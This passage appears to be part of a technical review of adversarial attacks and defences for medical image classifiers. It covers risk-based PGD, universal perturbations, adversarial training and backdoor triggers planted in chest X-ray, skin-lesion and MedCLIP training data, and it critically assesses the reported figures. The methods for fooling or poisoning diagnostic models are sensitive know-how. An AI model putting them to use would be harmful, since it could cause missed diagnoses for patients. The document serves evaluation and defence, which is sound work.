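The attacker first finds the disease $y^*$ to which the model gives the highest probability. He then runs targeted PGD, but instead of a single target label he uses the whole row of $C$ for that disease. In their example, atelectasis often accompanies infiltration and pneumothorax seldom does, so on an X-ray classified as infiltration the attack tries to raise the probability of pneumothorax more than that of atelectasis. The team scores the result by multiplying each output on the attacked image $x^*$ by its value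 in the row and adding up:

$$RISK = \sum_j \hat{y}_j(x^*) \, C_{y^*,j}$$

A high score means the model now gives high probabilities to diseases that rarely accompany its original answer. The team tried three loss functions and got similar results. The next table shows robust accuracy on ChestX-ray14 images with cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, when each attack used the target model's own gradients.

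| Model | Top-1, ordinary PGD | Top-1, risk-based | Top-3, ordinary PGD | Top-3, risk-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.78% | 2.69% | 21.41% | 12.43% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.19% | 6.28% | 8.19% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 0.19% | 34.94% | 16.50% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 8.16% | 0.69% | 27.94% | 1.75% |
| RSNA pneumonia | 8.09% | 0% | 21.16% | 0% |
| AllD | 4.78% | 3.00% | 32.12% | 11.12% |

Ghamizi and colleagues take the fall from 13.78% to 2.69% as evidence that the risk-based attack is more dangerous, but it is also evidence that the ordinary, untargeted attack was weak. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, including the ones that the risk-based attacker wants, so a well-run untargeted attack should do at least as much damage within the same budget. If the budgets were equal, the ChestX-ray14 model's top-1 accuracy against a capable attacker was at most 2.69%, and the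 claim that earlier researchers had exaggerated PGD's success loses most of its support.

However, the ChestX-ray14 model still had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 under the risk-based attacks, only slightly below 0.79, which every model exceeded without an attack. Three other models had an AUROC of 0.5 with every loss function, the score a model gets by giving every image the same probability. An attack that works normally would push the AUROC well below 0.5, so these scores may be a side effect of missing labels or untrained outputs.

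Weighting errors by their harm is sound, but rarity is a poor measure of harm. Hernia is very rare in ChestX-ray14, so it seldom occurs with any other finding. Unless the rescaling corrects for this, hernia will be a favoured target on nearly every X-ray. A radiologist may also notice an implausible combination more easily than a plausible one. The score also does not measure whether the model still predicts the true disease, although a missed pneumothorax can be an emergency.

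The team is right that testers should say what the target and the surrogate were trained on and choose a measure that fits the task, because the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. By mean squared error, the RSNA model is the most robust of the six under the risk-based attacks, although its top-1 and top-3 accuracy are both 0%. The experiment does not show which collection produces the most robust models, or that models with many outputs resist PGD. The claim that mixing collections makes models less robust conflicts with the team's own finding that AllD did best on top-3 accuracy.

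### Tests with a clean baseline

In 2020, Rao, Cao and colleagues had already reported a more informative test in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, which is not one of the sixteen papers. They trained four networks on six CheXpert labels, including "no finding", so a healthy X-ray has its own positive label and the tester doesn't have to invent one. CheXpert also marks some diseases as uncertain, and the team counted these as present for atelectasis and oedema and as absent for the other labels. They measured the average AUROC before and after PGD, and always used the DenseNet-121 to make the attacked images.

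| Target | Unaltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (white-box) | 0.878 | 0.027 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.874 | 0.280 |
| VGG16 | 0.884 | 0.335 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.827 | 0.452 |

The white-box attack is by far the strongest, as expected, and the six-output model fails almost as completely as the two-class models did. The study's main weakness is its perturbation budget of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that allows changes of about 76 brightness steps, far more than anyone could overlook. The team also found that AUROC falls steeply at budgets below 0.1, but that range still includes changes of up to 25 steps.

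Rao and colleagues also found that too large a budget can weaken an attack. With 40-step PGD, AUROC stopped falling and began to rise at a budget of about 0.3. In Ghamizi's experiment, top-1 accuracy was already rising between 0.5/255 and 4/255. Those budgets are at least about twenty times smaller, so too large a budget probably doesn't explain that rise. Rao's team had little success with targeted attacks on several labels, and suggested that methods designed for single-label models may not suit the task.

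*CoRPA* (2025) tested seven networks on six classes from MIMIC-CXR. It reports their performance on original and attacked images, along with success rates for FGSM, PGD and SimBA, an attack that needs only the model's output probabilities. Its main measure is mean average precision, which drops when a model gives healthy images some of the highest scores, ranking them above diseased ones. When a disease is rare, a model can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms for every real case, which lowers its average precision.

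Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) give the clearest definition of a successful attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. They mainly study attacks made with an image generator, but they also ran FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner on three networks with 15 outputs. For each disease, they set the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms on validation images. They count an attack as successful only if the model misses every disease the patient has, regardless of any false diagnoses it adds. For a patient with effusion and atelectasis, hiding only the atelectasis counts as a failure. The rule is easy to interpret, but it undercounts harm, since a missed pneumothorax is dangerous even if the model still reports an effusion.

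PGD reduced the AUROC of their DenseNet from 0.832 to 0.564, their ResNet from 0.781 to 0.503, and their EfficientNet from 0.799 to 0.496. The models lost nearly all their ability to distinguish diseased from healthy images, but the attack was probably weaker than it could have been. FGSM, normally the weaker attack, reduced the DenseNet's AUROC further, to 0.523. A strong white-box attack should also push the AUROC far below 0.5, as it did in Rao's test.

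Ghamizi and colleagues recommend AutoAttack as a stronger standard than PGD, but they didn't use it, and neither did Rao's or Pal's team. Mouton and colleagues used it, but only on images with one label each. The usual version of AutoAttack assumes that each image has exactly one correct class, so testers would have to adapt it for models that predict many diseases at once.

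## Universal perturbations and training on attacked images

Most attacks on medical classifiers compute a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of small pixel changes that fools a classifier on most of the images an attacker adds it to. The attacker computes it once and can then add it to each new image. An adversarial patch can also be reused, but it is easy to see. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) computed universal perturbations from medical images, used them to attack seven networks, and then tried to defend one of the networks by retraining it. A year later, Minagi and colleagues from the same group computed theirs from ordinary photographs.

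### Building one pattern for all images

The attacker needs the model's weights and a set of images, in this case the training images. The pattern $\rho$ starts at zero. The program picks an image $x$ at random, adds the current pattern and runs the classifier. If the answer has already changed, it moves on to the next image. If not, it computes a small FGSM step $\delta(x)$ that pushes this image towards a wrong answer, and adds the step to the pattern:

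$$\rho \leftarrow \Pi_{\xi}\left(\rho + \delta(x)\right)$$

The operator $\Pi_{\xi}$ shrinks the pattern whenever it grows beyond the permitted size $\xi$. A step that works on one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the program goes through the images up to 15 times. The targeted version uses targeted FGSM steps and skips images to which the model already gives the attacker's chosen label.

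A linear model shows why one pattern can work on many images. Its gradient is the same list of weights for every image, so a pattern that raises the score of one X-ray raises the score of every X-ray by the same amount. Such a pattern can change the model's answers from healthy to diseased or from diseased to healthy, but not both. If a test set has equal numbers of healthy and diseased images, the pattern can change at most about half of an accurate model's answers.

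### Success rates on skin lesions and children's X-rays

Hirano's team split the 10,015 training images of the 2018 ISIC skin-lesion challenge, which cover seven diagnoses, into 7,000 for training and 3,015 for testing. They also drew 1,800 training and 540 test images, half of them normal, from the paediatric pneumonia set. All seven networks started from ImageNet weights. Their average accuracy before the attack was 87.3% on skin lesions and 98.4% on X-rays.

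The team set the pattern's size as a percentage of the average image's size, measuring size as the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. At 4%, a typical pixel changes by about 5 brightness steps on X-rays and 7 on skin lesions. In a second version, which limits each pixel separately, 4% allows about 10 steps. Hirano and colleagues describe the changes as almost imperceptible, but they are several times larger than the single-step changes Ma's team used to reduce accuracy to nearly zero by attacking each image individually.

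The untargeted columns show the fooling rate (the share of answers that change). The targeted columns show the share of images that receive the attacker's label when the pattern is half as large as in the untargeted attacks.

| Network | Skin, untargeted (4%) | X-rays, untargeted (4%) | Skin, target "melanoma" (2%) | X-rays, target "normal" (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 92.2% | 81.7% | 94.4% | 96.1% |
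| VGG16 | 87.6% | 49.8% | 40.4% | 95.6% |
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 49.3% | 64.6% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 72.6% | 92.4% | 95.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 94.5% | 78.0% | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.8% | 69.8% | 90.5% | 94.8% |
| DenseNet-169 | 93.8% | 67.6% | 92.9% | 95.7% |

In the untargeted tests, random patterns of the same size changed only 5% to 17% of answers on skin lesions and 2% to 7% on X-rays.

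The two VGG networks gave almost every attacked X-ray the same answer. VGG16 called nearly all of them pneumonia, and VGG19 called nearly all of them normal. This gives a rate near 50%, which makes the networks look more robust. A single pattern could do no more than this to a linear model. On Inception-v3, one pattern caused most normal X-rays to be classified as pneumonia and most pneumonia X-rays as normal, which is only possible because the network is not linear.

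Half of the X-rays were already normal, so the targeted rates also need careful interpretation. For Inception-v3, a rate of 96.1% means that the pattern hid roughly nine in ten cases of pneumonia. When the attacker targeted "mole" in the skin-lesion test, the network gave 93.3% of images that label, but it did so for 65.6% with random noise, because two thirds of the test images are moles. The pattern therefore changed the diagnosis to "mole" for about 80% of the images that the network would otherwise have labeled as something else.

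The untargeted skin attack caused most images to be classified into two rare classes: dermatofibroma, a benign growth, and a class of precancerous and very early cancerous lesions. Only 137 test images belong to either class, so assigning every image to them changes almost every answer. This raises the fooling rate, as Hirano and colleagues note. But the fooling rate is a poor measure of harm, because a melanoma labelled precancerous would still worry a doctor, while one labelled dermatofibroma might not.

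The patterns transferred poorly to other architectures. Untargeted ones built on Inception-v3 changed about 45% of those models' answers on skin lesions and about 10% on X-rays. Targeted ones did no better than random noise. Hirano and colleagues call universal perturbations a more realistic threat because they take little computation to use, but an attacker would first need the model or a close copy of it.

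### Retraining against universal perturbations

The team then tried to make Inception-v3 resistant. They computed ten universal perturbations, added one at random to each image in half of the training set, left the other half unchanged and trained the network for five more passes. They repeated this five times. After each round they computed a new perturbation against the retrained network, as a real attacker would.

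Retraining lowered the fooling rate on X-rays from 81.7% to 46.7%. But after the last round the network classified most attacked images as normal, so it still missed most of the pneumonia. Retraining had brought it to about the level of the undefended VGG19. On skin lesions the fooling rate fell only from 92.2% to 82.1%. The wrong answer also kept changing, with most images classified as benign keratosis after the fourth round and as melanoma after the fifth.

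The defence worked better against targeted attacks. The share of attacked X-rays classified as "pneumonia" fell from about 95% to about 50%, the same as with no attack. The share of attacked skin-lesion images classified as "melanoma" fell from about 95% to about 30%, compared with 10% with no attack. Accuracy on unaltered images did not change in either case.

One likely reason for the weak results is that the network was trained on only ten patterns per round. It could become robust to those ten and remain vulnerable to others.

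### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Standard adversarial training avoids fixed patterns by computing a new attack on every image at every step. Madry and co-authors wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most, usually with a few steps of PGD. The defender then works on the outer problem, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on these attacked images with their correct labels. The attacker repeats the search on the new weights. Ten PGD steps add ten passes through the network to each update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

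For a small budget, the inner maximum is approximately

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Adversarial training therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on how strongly the loss responds to each pixel. The penalty makes the network harder to fool but can also make it less accurate. The non-robust features that Mouton's team studied help predict a disease, but a network that relies on them is penalized at every pixel involved.

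### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked X-rays

Han, Nebelung and colleagues in Aachen (2021) argued in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* that large chest X-ray collections make this loss of accuracy avoidable. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 X-rays from CheXpert, using ten PGD steps and a budget of 0.005, about 1.3 brightness levels.

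Their main change concerned batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that rescales the internal values. It subtracts the average over the current batch of images, divides by the spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Attacked images produce different internal values from clean ones, so a single set of these parameters has to be a compromise. Han's team gave the network two sets, $\gamma$ for clean images and $\gamma'$ for attacked ones, with all other weights $\theta'$ shared:

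$$\min_{\theta',\gamma,\gamma'} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta',\gamma; x,y) + \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta',\gamma'; x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Han and colleagues' curves show that under PGD, the ordinary network's AUROC fell steeply at budgets up to 0.01, while the adversarially trained network's fell only slightly. On clean CheXpert images, they found no significant difference in AUROC between the ordinary network and the one with two sets of parameters, except for pneumonia, where adversarial training gave less accurate and less stable results. They suggest the cause is a lack of examples, since only 2.4% of CheXpert images show pneumonia.

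The AUROC for cardiomegaly, oedema and pneumothorax kept rising with more training data when the model had two sets of parameters, but with one set it was about the same whether the team trained on a tenth of CheXpert or all of it.

The test that found "no significant difference" could easily have missed a moderate loss, because it used only 202 X-rays and the team counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. Their second test used 22,433 images from ChestX-ray14 and seven labels that the two collections share. In that test, the network with two sets came close to the ordinary one but did slightly worse on cardiomegaly, oedema and atelectasis.

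A more serious problem is that a hospital does not know which images someone has attacked, so it cannot choose the right set of parameters for each one. Han and colleagues attribute the accuracy to the set for clean images and the robustness to the set for attacked images. A hospital that always used the clean-image set might lose much of the protection, and an attacker would craft images against whichever set it used. The results therefore do not show that one fixed network can be both robust and as accurate as an ordinary one.

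Han's team also asked six radiologists to judge saliency maps like those Ma's team drew. For 100 chest X-rays, they rated how well each map pointed to the disease, from 0 (no connection) to 5 (clear and unambiguous). The average was 0.57 for the ordinary network, 2.20 after adversarial training with one set of parameters, and 2.69 with two sets. Training with random noise helped less. In a separate comparison by one radiologist, the maps scored 1.14 or 1.35 after training with noise, depending on its strength, and 2.14 after adversarial training.

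Even the best average rating was below 3, the score for a definite but partial match. The maps had improved from useless to sometimes helpful, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the maps improve diagnosis.

### A melanoma model and CheXNet

Xu and colleagues report what looks like a nearly complete defence. Their attack, PGD with a budget of 4/255 and only four steps, reduced CheXNet's average AUROC on ChestX-ray14 from 0.807 to 0.308 and the melanoma model's from 0.744 to 0. They then compared standard adversarial training with two variants. One picks a random budget and number of steps for each batch. The other adds a term that makes the network's output more stable on images it tends to get wrong. The table gives accuracy.

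| | Melanoma (ISIC) | CheXNet (ChestX-ray14) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, ordinary training | 87.5% | 86.5% |
| Attacked, ordinary training | 0% | 45.0% |
| Attacked, standard adversarial training | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| Attacked, random budgets and steps | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Attacked, extra stability term | 82.8% | – |

The results after the defence include only accuracy, not AUROC. Most of the fourteen diseases are absent from any given X-ray, so a program that always answered "absent" would be right more than 90% of the time on ChestX-ray14, which is better than any of the CheXNet figures.

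The melanoma result raises the same doubt. Xu and colleagues give clean-image accuracies for five other networks, and all of them correspond to whole numbers of images out of 379, the size of the 2016 ISIC test set. In that set 304 lesions are benign, so a program that always answered "benign" would score 80.2%, the same as standard adversarial training. The variant with random budgets scored slightly higher, but in a separate test with blur, noise, rotation and similar changes, its answers changed 0.0% of the time, as one would expect from a network that gives nearly every image the same answer.

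The published figures do not prove that the defended networks had stopped detecting disease, but they cannot rule it out. Xu and colleagues also do not report the defended networks' accuracy on clean images, so the defence's effect on that accuracy is unknown.

### AutoAttack on medical images

A four-step attack is a weak test because a defended network can make PGD fail without being robust. If the loss is almost flat around an image, or very jagged, the gradient gives PGD no useful direction even though a successful perturbation exists. AutoAttack, a test suite by Croce and Hein, reduces this risk by running four different attacks:

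- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR uses a loss based on the gaps between the network's highest scores, which keeps working when the network is so confident that the ordinary loss barely changes.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square uses no gradients. It changes random square regions and keeps the changes that bring the output closer to a mistake.

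An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still labels it correctly under every attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that a suite with a gradient-free attack is unlikely to inflate the score of a defence that merely hides its gradients.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Raj and Pradeepan (2025) ran only two of the suite's attacks, APGD-CE and Square, on 3,297 images from the ISIC Archive, which they divided into benign and malignant. Leaving out APGD-DLR is understandable, since its loss needs at least three classes. They trained with a budget of 2/255 and tested with 4/255.

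| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | FGSM, adversarial training | AutoAttack (part), adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 88.9% | 60.2% | 82.7% | 27.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 46.5% | 80.8% | 7.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 0.2% |

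They conclude that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with some design ideas from transformers, is much easier to defend than the other networks tested. But three of the networks were far more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, which should not happen. On clean images, the defended ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.45 and the defended EfficientNet 0.39, both worse than guessing.

Batch normalisation may be the cause. If the team trained these networks only on attacked images, the normalisation would fit those images and distort clean ones, much as one would expect from Han's work. ConvNeXt's normalisation does not depend on the batch, so the network's advantage may have little to do with the features that Neethunath and colleagues credit, such as larger filters. They also trained each network only once.

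Mouton and colleagues provide a more reliable test with AutoAttack, although only on thumbnails. They used a method called TRADES, which trains on clean and attacked images together:

$$L_{TRADES} = L\left(f(x), y\right) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x) \,\Vert\, f(x+\delta)\right)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second measures how much an attack changes the output probabilities. The parameter $\beta$, here 5, sets the balance between the two terms. On PneumoniaMNIST, AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 reduced the defended network's balanced accuracy from 83.7% to 73.9%.

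This shows that adversarial training can work on chest X-rays, at least at 32 by 32 pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels for the attacker to change, so it may be much harder to defend with the same budget.

In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) combined adversarial training with ordinary image changes such as altered contrast. On 6,432 X-rays showing COVID-19, pneumonia or neither, they report better robustness than six other methods and high accuracy on unattacked images. They tested with 20 steps of PGD, which is a stronger test than four steps but can still overstate robustness if the model's gradients are masked.

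Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested whether a suitable design could help against attacks without adversarial training. ZACH-ViT is a small transformer that ignores where in the image each piece came from. They trained it and three other small networks on only 50 images per class. Ten-step PGD reduced ZACH-ViT's score from 0.81 to 0.23 on PneumoniaMNIST and from an already low 0.30 to 0.07 on DermaMNIST, with the attacked scores averaged over budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They warn that these short attacks are not a full assessment, but a stronger attack could only lower the scores, so the design does not solve the problem.

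### The cost in clean accuracy

The same trade-off appears with everyday photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares defended models on ImageNet with a reference model that correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images. The defended models scored between 50% and 84% on clean images, and between 26% and 64% under AutoAttack. They were also less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture.

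For medical images, the loss of accuracy from adversarial training varies a great deal. Mouton's team lost 12.5 percentage points on microscope images of tissue (from 88.6% to 76.1%) and 10.3 on retinal scans. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports that adversarial training on the 2020 ISIC images reduced attack success by 58% and clean accuracy by 12%. These figures are not usable as evidence, because the experiment described tampers with the training images rather than the test images, and the paper gives no settings for the attacks that the defence supposedly stopped.

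Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Neethunath's ConvNeXt, the most favourable skin-lesion result, lost 5.5 points on clean images but gained 61 under attack, from 12.7% to 73.8%. If $f$ is the share of images that someone has attacked, the defended network makes fewer mistakes overall only when

$$61.1 f > 5.5 (1 - f)$$

which means that $f$ must exceed about 8%. For Mouton's tissue images, the threshold is between 14% and 18%. No hospital is likely to face attacks on that scale, so a hospital that only wanted to minimise the number of wrong diagnoses would choose the ordinary network. An insurer that pays claims on a classifier's answer might reasonably decide otherwise, because fraudsters would choose the images on which a wrong answer costs it the most.

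## Hidden triggers planted in training images

Adversarial training relies on genuine training images and labels. An attacker who can change them can teach the classifier to make a mistake. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a false label, such as "pneumonia". The network learns to associate the trigger with pneumonia. It still classifies ordinary X-rays normally, but labels X-rays containing the trigger as pneumonia. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), such an attack must succeed on marked images without reducing performance on clean ones.

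Dong and colleagues define medical adversarial attacks as attacks on a trained network, while *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) places poisoning before training. A backdoor attacker doesn't need the model's weights or a surrogate model, because a network of any architecture may learn the trigger if it is trained on the altered images. But the attacker does need access to the training data, possibly years before benefiting from the attack.

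### A few black pixels on a chest X-ray

*Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) tested backdoors on ChestX-ray14 with all fourteen disease labels. The attacker can alter the training set but does not know how the victim will train the network. The team placed black squares, from 1 by 1 to 4 by 4 pixels, on 40% of the training images as triggers. They falsely labeled each marked image as showing one target disease and none of the other thirteen.

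The team trained a DenseNet-121 four times with different random seeds. They counted the attack as successful when the network gave the target disease a probability of at least 0.6 on a marked image from a patient without that disease. The table shows the highest average value in any epoch (one pass through the training images). The last column shows how well the network recognised the patients' real diseases on marked images, so a lower value is better for the attacker.

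| Trigger | Attack success | AUROC, clean images | AUROC, marked images, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 57.4% | 0.846 | 0.848 |
| 1 × 1 | 100% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 2 × 2 | 100% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 3 × 3 | 99.9% | 0.851 | 0.704 |
| 4 × 4 | 100% | 0.850 | 0.727 |

Even in the worst epoch, the 3 by 3 trigger had a success rate of 99.4%, or 67.4% if success required a probability of 0.9. Placing it at a random position instead of the centre lowered the worst-epoch rate only to 96.3%. On clean images, the network performed as well as the control.

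The evidence for a single-pixel trigger is weaker than its 100% success rate suggests. The highest AUROC for the patients' real diseases was the same on marked images as on clean ones, so the network probably ignored the trigger in at least one epoch. The control, which had no backdoor, still reached 57.4% "success" in its best epoch. This shows how much choosing the best epoch can inflate an attack's success rate, and an attacker who doesn't control the training can't choose when it stops.

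The AUROC of 0.85 on clean images is also less impressive than it looks. Nwadike and colleagues pooled every pair of image and disease into one calculation, which rewards a network for giving common diseases such as infiltration higher scores than rare ones such as hernia. Based on the collection's label counts, a program that ignored the X-ray and gave each disease its overall frequency would score about 0.75. The backdoored network scored no worse than an ordinary one, but this measure could easily miss poorer detection of a single rare disease.

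The biggest limitation is the high share of poisoned images. In the official ChestX-ray14 training split, 40% would be about 34,600 images, all carrying the same disease label. The most common disease in the real collection, infiltration, appears on about 18% of images, so anyone who compared the label counts with the published ones would notice. The team also don't report whether they added the marks before or after shrinking the X-rays. A 3 by 3 pixel square added to one of the NIH's 1,024 by 1,024 files would shrink to less than one pixel at 224 by 224, so an attack that altered the original files might work less well than the experiment implies.

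A hospital could easily overlook the use of a backdoor. The best overall AUROC was 0.852 when 0.1% of the test images carried the trigger and 0.847 when 1% did. It fell visibly, to 0.761, only when 10% did.

### Pen marks as triggers in skin images

Some ISIC images show pen marks that doctors drew on the skin around a mole. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) used these marks as a trigger in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*. They found 335 images with pen marks, 294 benign and 41 malignant, and labelled all of them malignant. They then added images to bring both classes to 3,350 and trained a ResNet-50 from random weights.

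The network classified 95% of the test images correctly and 96% of the pen-marked ones as malignant. Before the relabelling, 88% of the pen-marked lesions were labelled benign, so the original labels gave no basis for associating pen marks with cancer. The false labels very probably caused the association.

Nikulins and colleagues describe this as poisoning 10% of the data, but 335 images are 10% of the malignant class and 5% of the whole set. Only 294 of them, or 4.4% of the set, had a false label. The test is small, at about 34 images (a tenth of 335). They also don't make clear whether the 95% accuracy counts "malignant" as the right answer for a marked benign mole.

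The network also classified a blank white image as malignant with 100% confidence, so something other than ink can evidently produce that answer. It did not call every image malignant, since it reached 95% accuracy on two equal classes. A better test would be to remove the pen mark from an image and check whether the diagnosis returns to benign. The experiment still shows that a trigger does not have to be digital. Accidental shortcuts, such as rulers that appear mostly with one diagnosis, can have a similar effect without an attacker.

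### Can explanation maps reveal a trigger?

Nwadike's team recommend explanation maps as a defence. They used Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. On a clean X-ray, the map from the last convolutional layer highlighted the centre of the lungs. When they added the trigger, the highlighted area moved towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. A map from a middle layer located the trigger more precisely, probably because a few black pixels are a simple pattern that early layers can detect.

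Nwadike and colleagues show this for one X-ray, at three points in training. They could compare its map with the map for the same X-ray without the trigger, but a radiologist would not have that clean image. A map centred on the breastbone might look odd, but a trigger placed over a plausible site of disease could produce a map that looks reasonable. They acknowledge that they did not test this.

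Heat maps help most when the trigger occupies a small, distinct area. In the skin-lesion study, all three heat-map methods highlighted the pen marks rather than the mole. In a separate test on brain MRI, the same team used a trigger that raised the black background from brightness 0 to 1, a change nobody would see. This trigger worked on every marked test image with three different architectures. A simple saliency map correctly highlighted the background, but Guided Grad-CAM and a third method highlighted other regions. With another trigger, which slightly distorted the whole scan, the methods could not clearly separate the trigger from the anatomy.

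Researchers can also use triggers to evaluate the explanation maps, since they know where the mark is. *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline* does this with X-rays from a COVID-19 study. *Gradual poisoning of a chest x-ray convolutional neural network* (Lee, 2025) also combines poisoning with explainability methods, but corrupts the network gradually.

An attacker who expects an explanation map can try to falsify it too. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a "fully disguising" backdoor, which changes the network's answer but leaves the explanation looking unchanged. Noppel and co-authors demonstrated it on small everyday photographs and traffic signs, not on medical images. So although an odd map is a good reason to distrust an answer, a normal one does not rule out a backdoor. Adaptive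 attackers cause the same difficulty for detectors of adversarial examples.

### Models that match X-rays with text

*Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on MedCLIP, a model that learns from chest X-rays and radiology text. MedCLIP turns each image or piece of text into a list of numbers and learns to give matching images and text similar lists. To diagnose an X-ray, it compares the image with short descriptions of each possible diagnosis and picks the closest.

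The texts need not come from the same patients as the X-rays. MedCLIP matches them by label. If the rows of $I$ hold the labels of the images in a training batch and the rows of $T$ those of the texts, the matching scores are

$$SM = \frac{I \cdot T^{\top}}{\lVert I \rVert \, \lVert T \rVert}$$

An X-ray with a correct "pneumonia" label matches every pneumonia text in the batch. If someone changes its label to "normal", it matches every normal text instead. Jin and colleagues argue that this multiplies the harm from each false label.

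They fine-tuned MedCLIP on part of MIMIC-CXR, with some of the images marked and mislabelled. In a second version of the attack, they first altered the model so that it would respond more strongly to the trigger. This simulates an attacker who downloads a published model, tampers with it and uploads it again. One of their test sets consisted of 200 images with pneumonia and 200 without from the RSNA pneumonia set, whose X-rays come from the NIH.

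The table gives results for two triggers: a black square covering about 2% of the image, and a faint pattern from an unrelated photograph, blended into the whole image. "Success" is the share of marked images that received the attacker's label, and "clean" is accuracy on unmarked images.

| Model and attack | Square, success | Square, clean | Faint pattern, success | Faint pattern, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
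| ResNet, false labels only | 50.8% | 74.1% | 91.6% | 66.5% |
| ResNet, model also altered | 63.2% | 70.6% | 99.2% | 72.4% |
| Transformer, false labels only | 34.4% | 75.9% | 99.9% | 66.8% |
| Transformer, model also altered | 47.3% | 75.5% | 100% | 72.4% |

The black square largely failed. If the marked images came equally from both classes, a reasonably balanced model that ignored the square would give the attacker's label about half the time. The faint pattern worked, but with false labels alone, accuracy on clean images was 8 to 9 points lower than with the square. Jin and colleagues say that the backdoored model stays effective on clean images, but they don't report the untouched model's accuracy on this set for comparison. On COVIDX, a set of COVID-19 X-rays, a white square succeeded about 98% of the time with false labels alone, so the result depends heavily on the images and the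 trigger.

The claim about multiplied harm remains unproven because the MedCLIP study did not run the same attack on a model trained with each X-ray's own report. The attack was much weaker with one image per batch and reached nearly full strength with four. But with one image and one text, MedCLIP has nothing to compare and its training loss is always zero, so fine-tuning would teach it almost nothing, whether or not the text matched the image.

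They also tried several defences on the COVIDX version with the white square. Distorting the images before classification lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.8% to 98.1%. A program trained to recognise backdoored models was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. PatchGuard, a method that masks suspicious parts of the image, could guarantee a correct answer for only 8.5% of images, and with it, accuracy on clean images was 36.9%.

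### How many poisoned images are enough?

The danger to a large public collection depends mostly on what share of the training images an attacker must alter, and these experiments do not establish that share. Nwadike's team altered 40% of the training images and Nikulins's team 5%. The paper on MedCLIP gives 0.05% in its summary, 0.5% in its results and 5% in its conclusion, so it cannot support a precise figure.

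*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* estimates that an attack needs only 100 to 500 poisoned samples, however large the training set. In its hypothetical example, an insider adds about 250 altered images to a set of one million, and a radiology system begins to miss early lung cancers in some groups of patients. The general claim also covers language models, which learn from very different data. In the official training part of ChestX-ray14, 250 images would be about 0.3%. A test with that share of images poisoned, several triggers and the original file size would be much more informative about the risk than another test with 40% poisoned.

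### Are the public collections at risk?

The three teams poisoned the data themselves, either by adding triggers and false labels or, for the skin images, by relabelling lesions that already had pen marks. None reports a poisoned copy of ChestX-ray14 or of an ISIC set in circulation, but they were not looking for one, so this is only weak evidence that any particular copy is clean.

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) warns about classifiers built from public data of uncertain origin. The warning applies to copies of ChestX-ray14, because anyone may use the collection without restriction and could publish an altered copy without touching the NIH's own files. A researcher who downloads a smaller version from someone else has to trust that person as well as the NIH.

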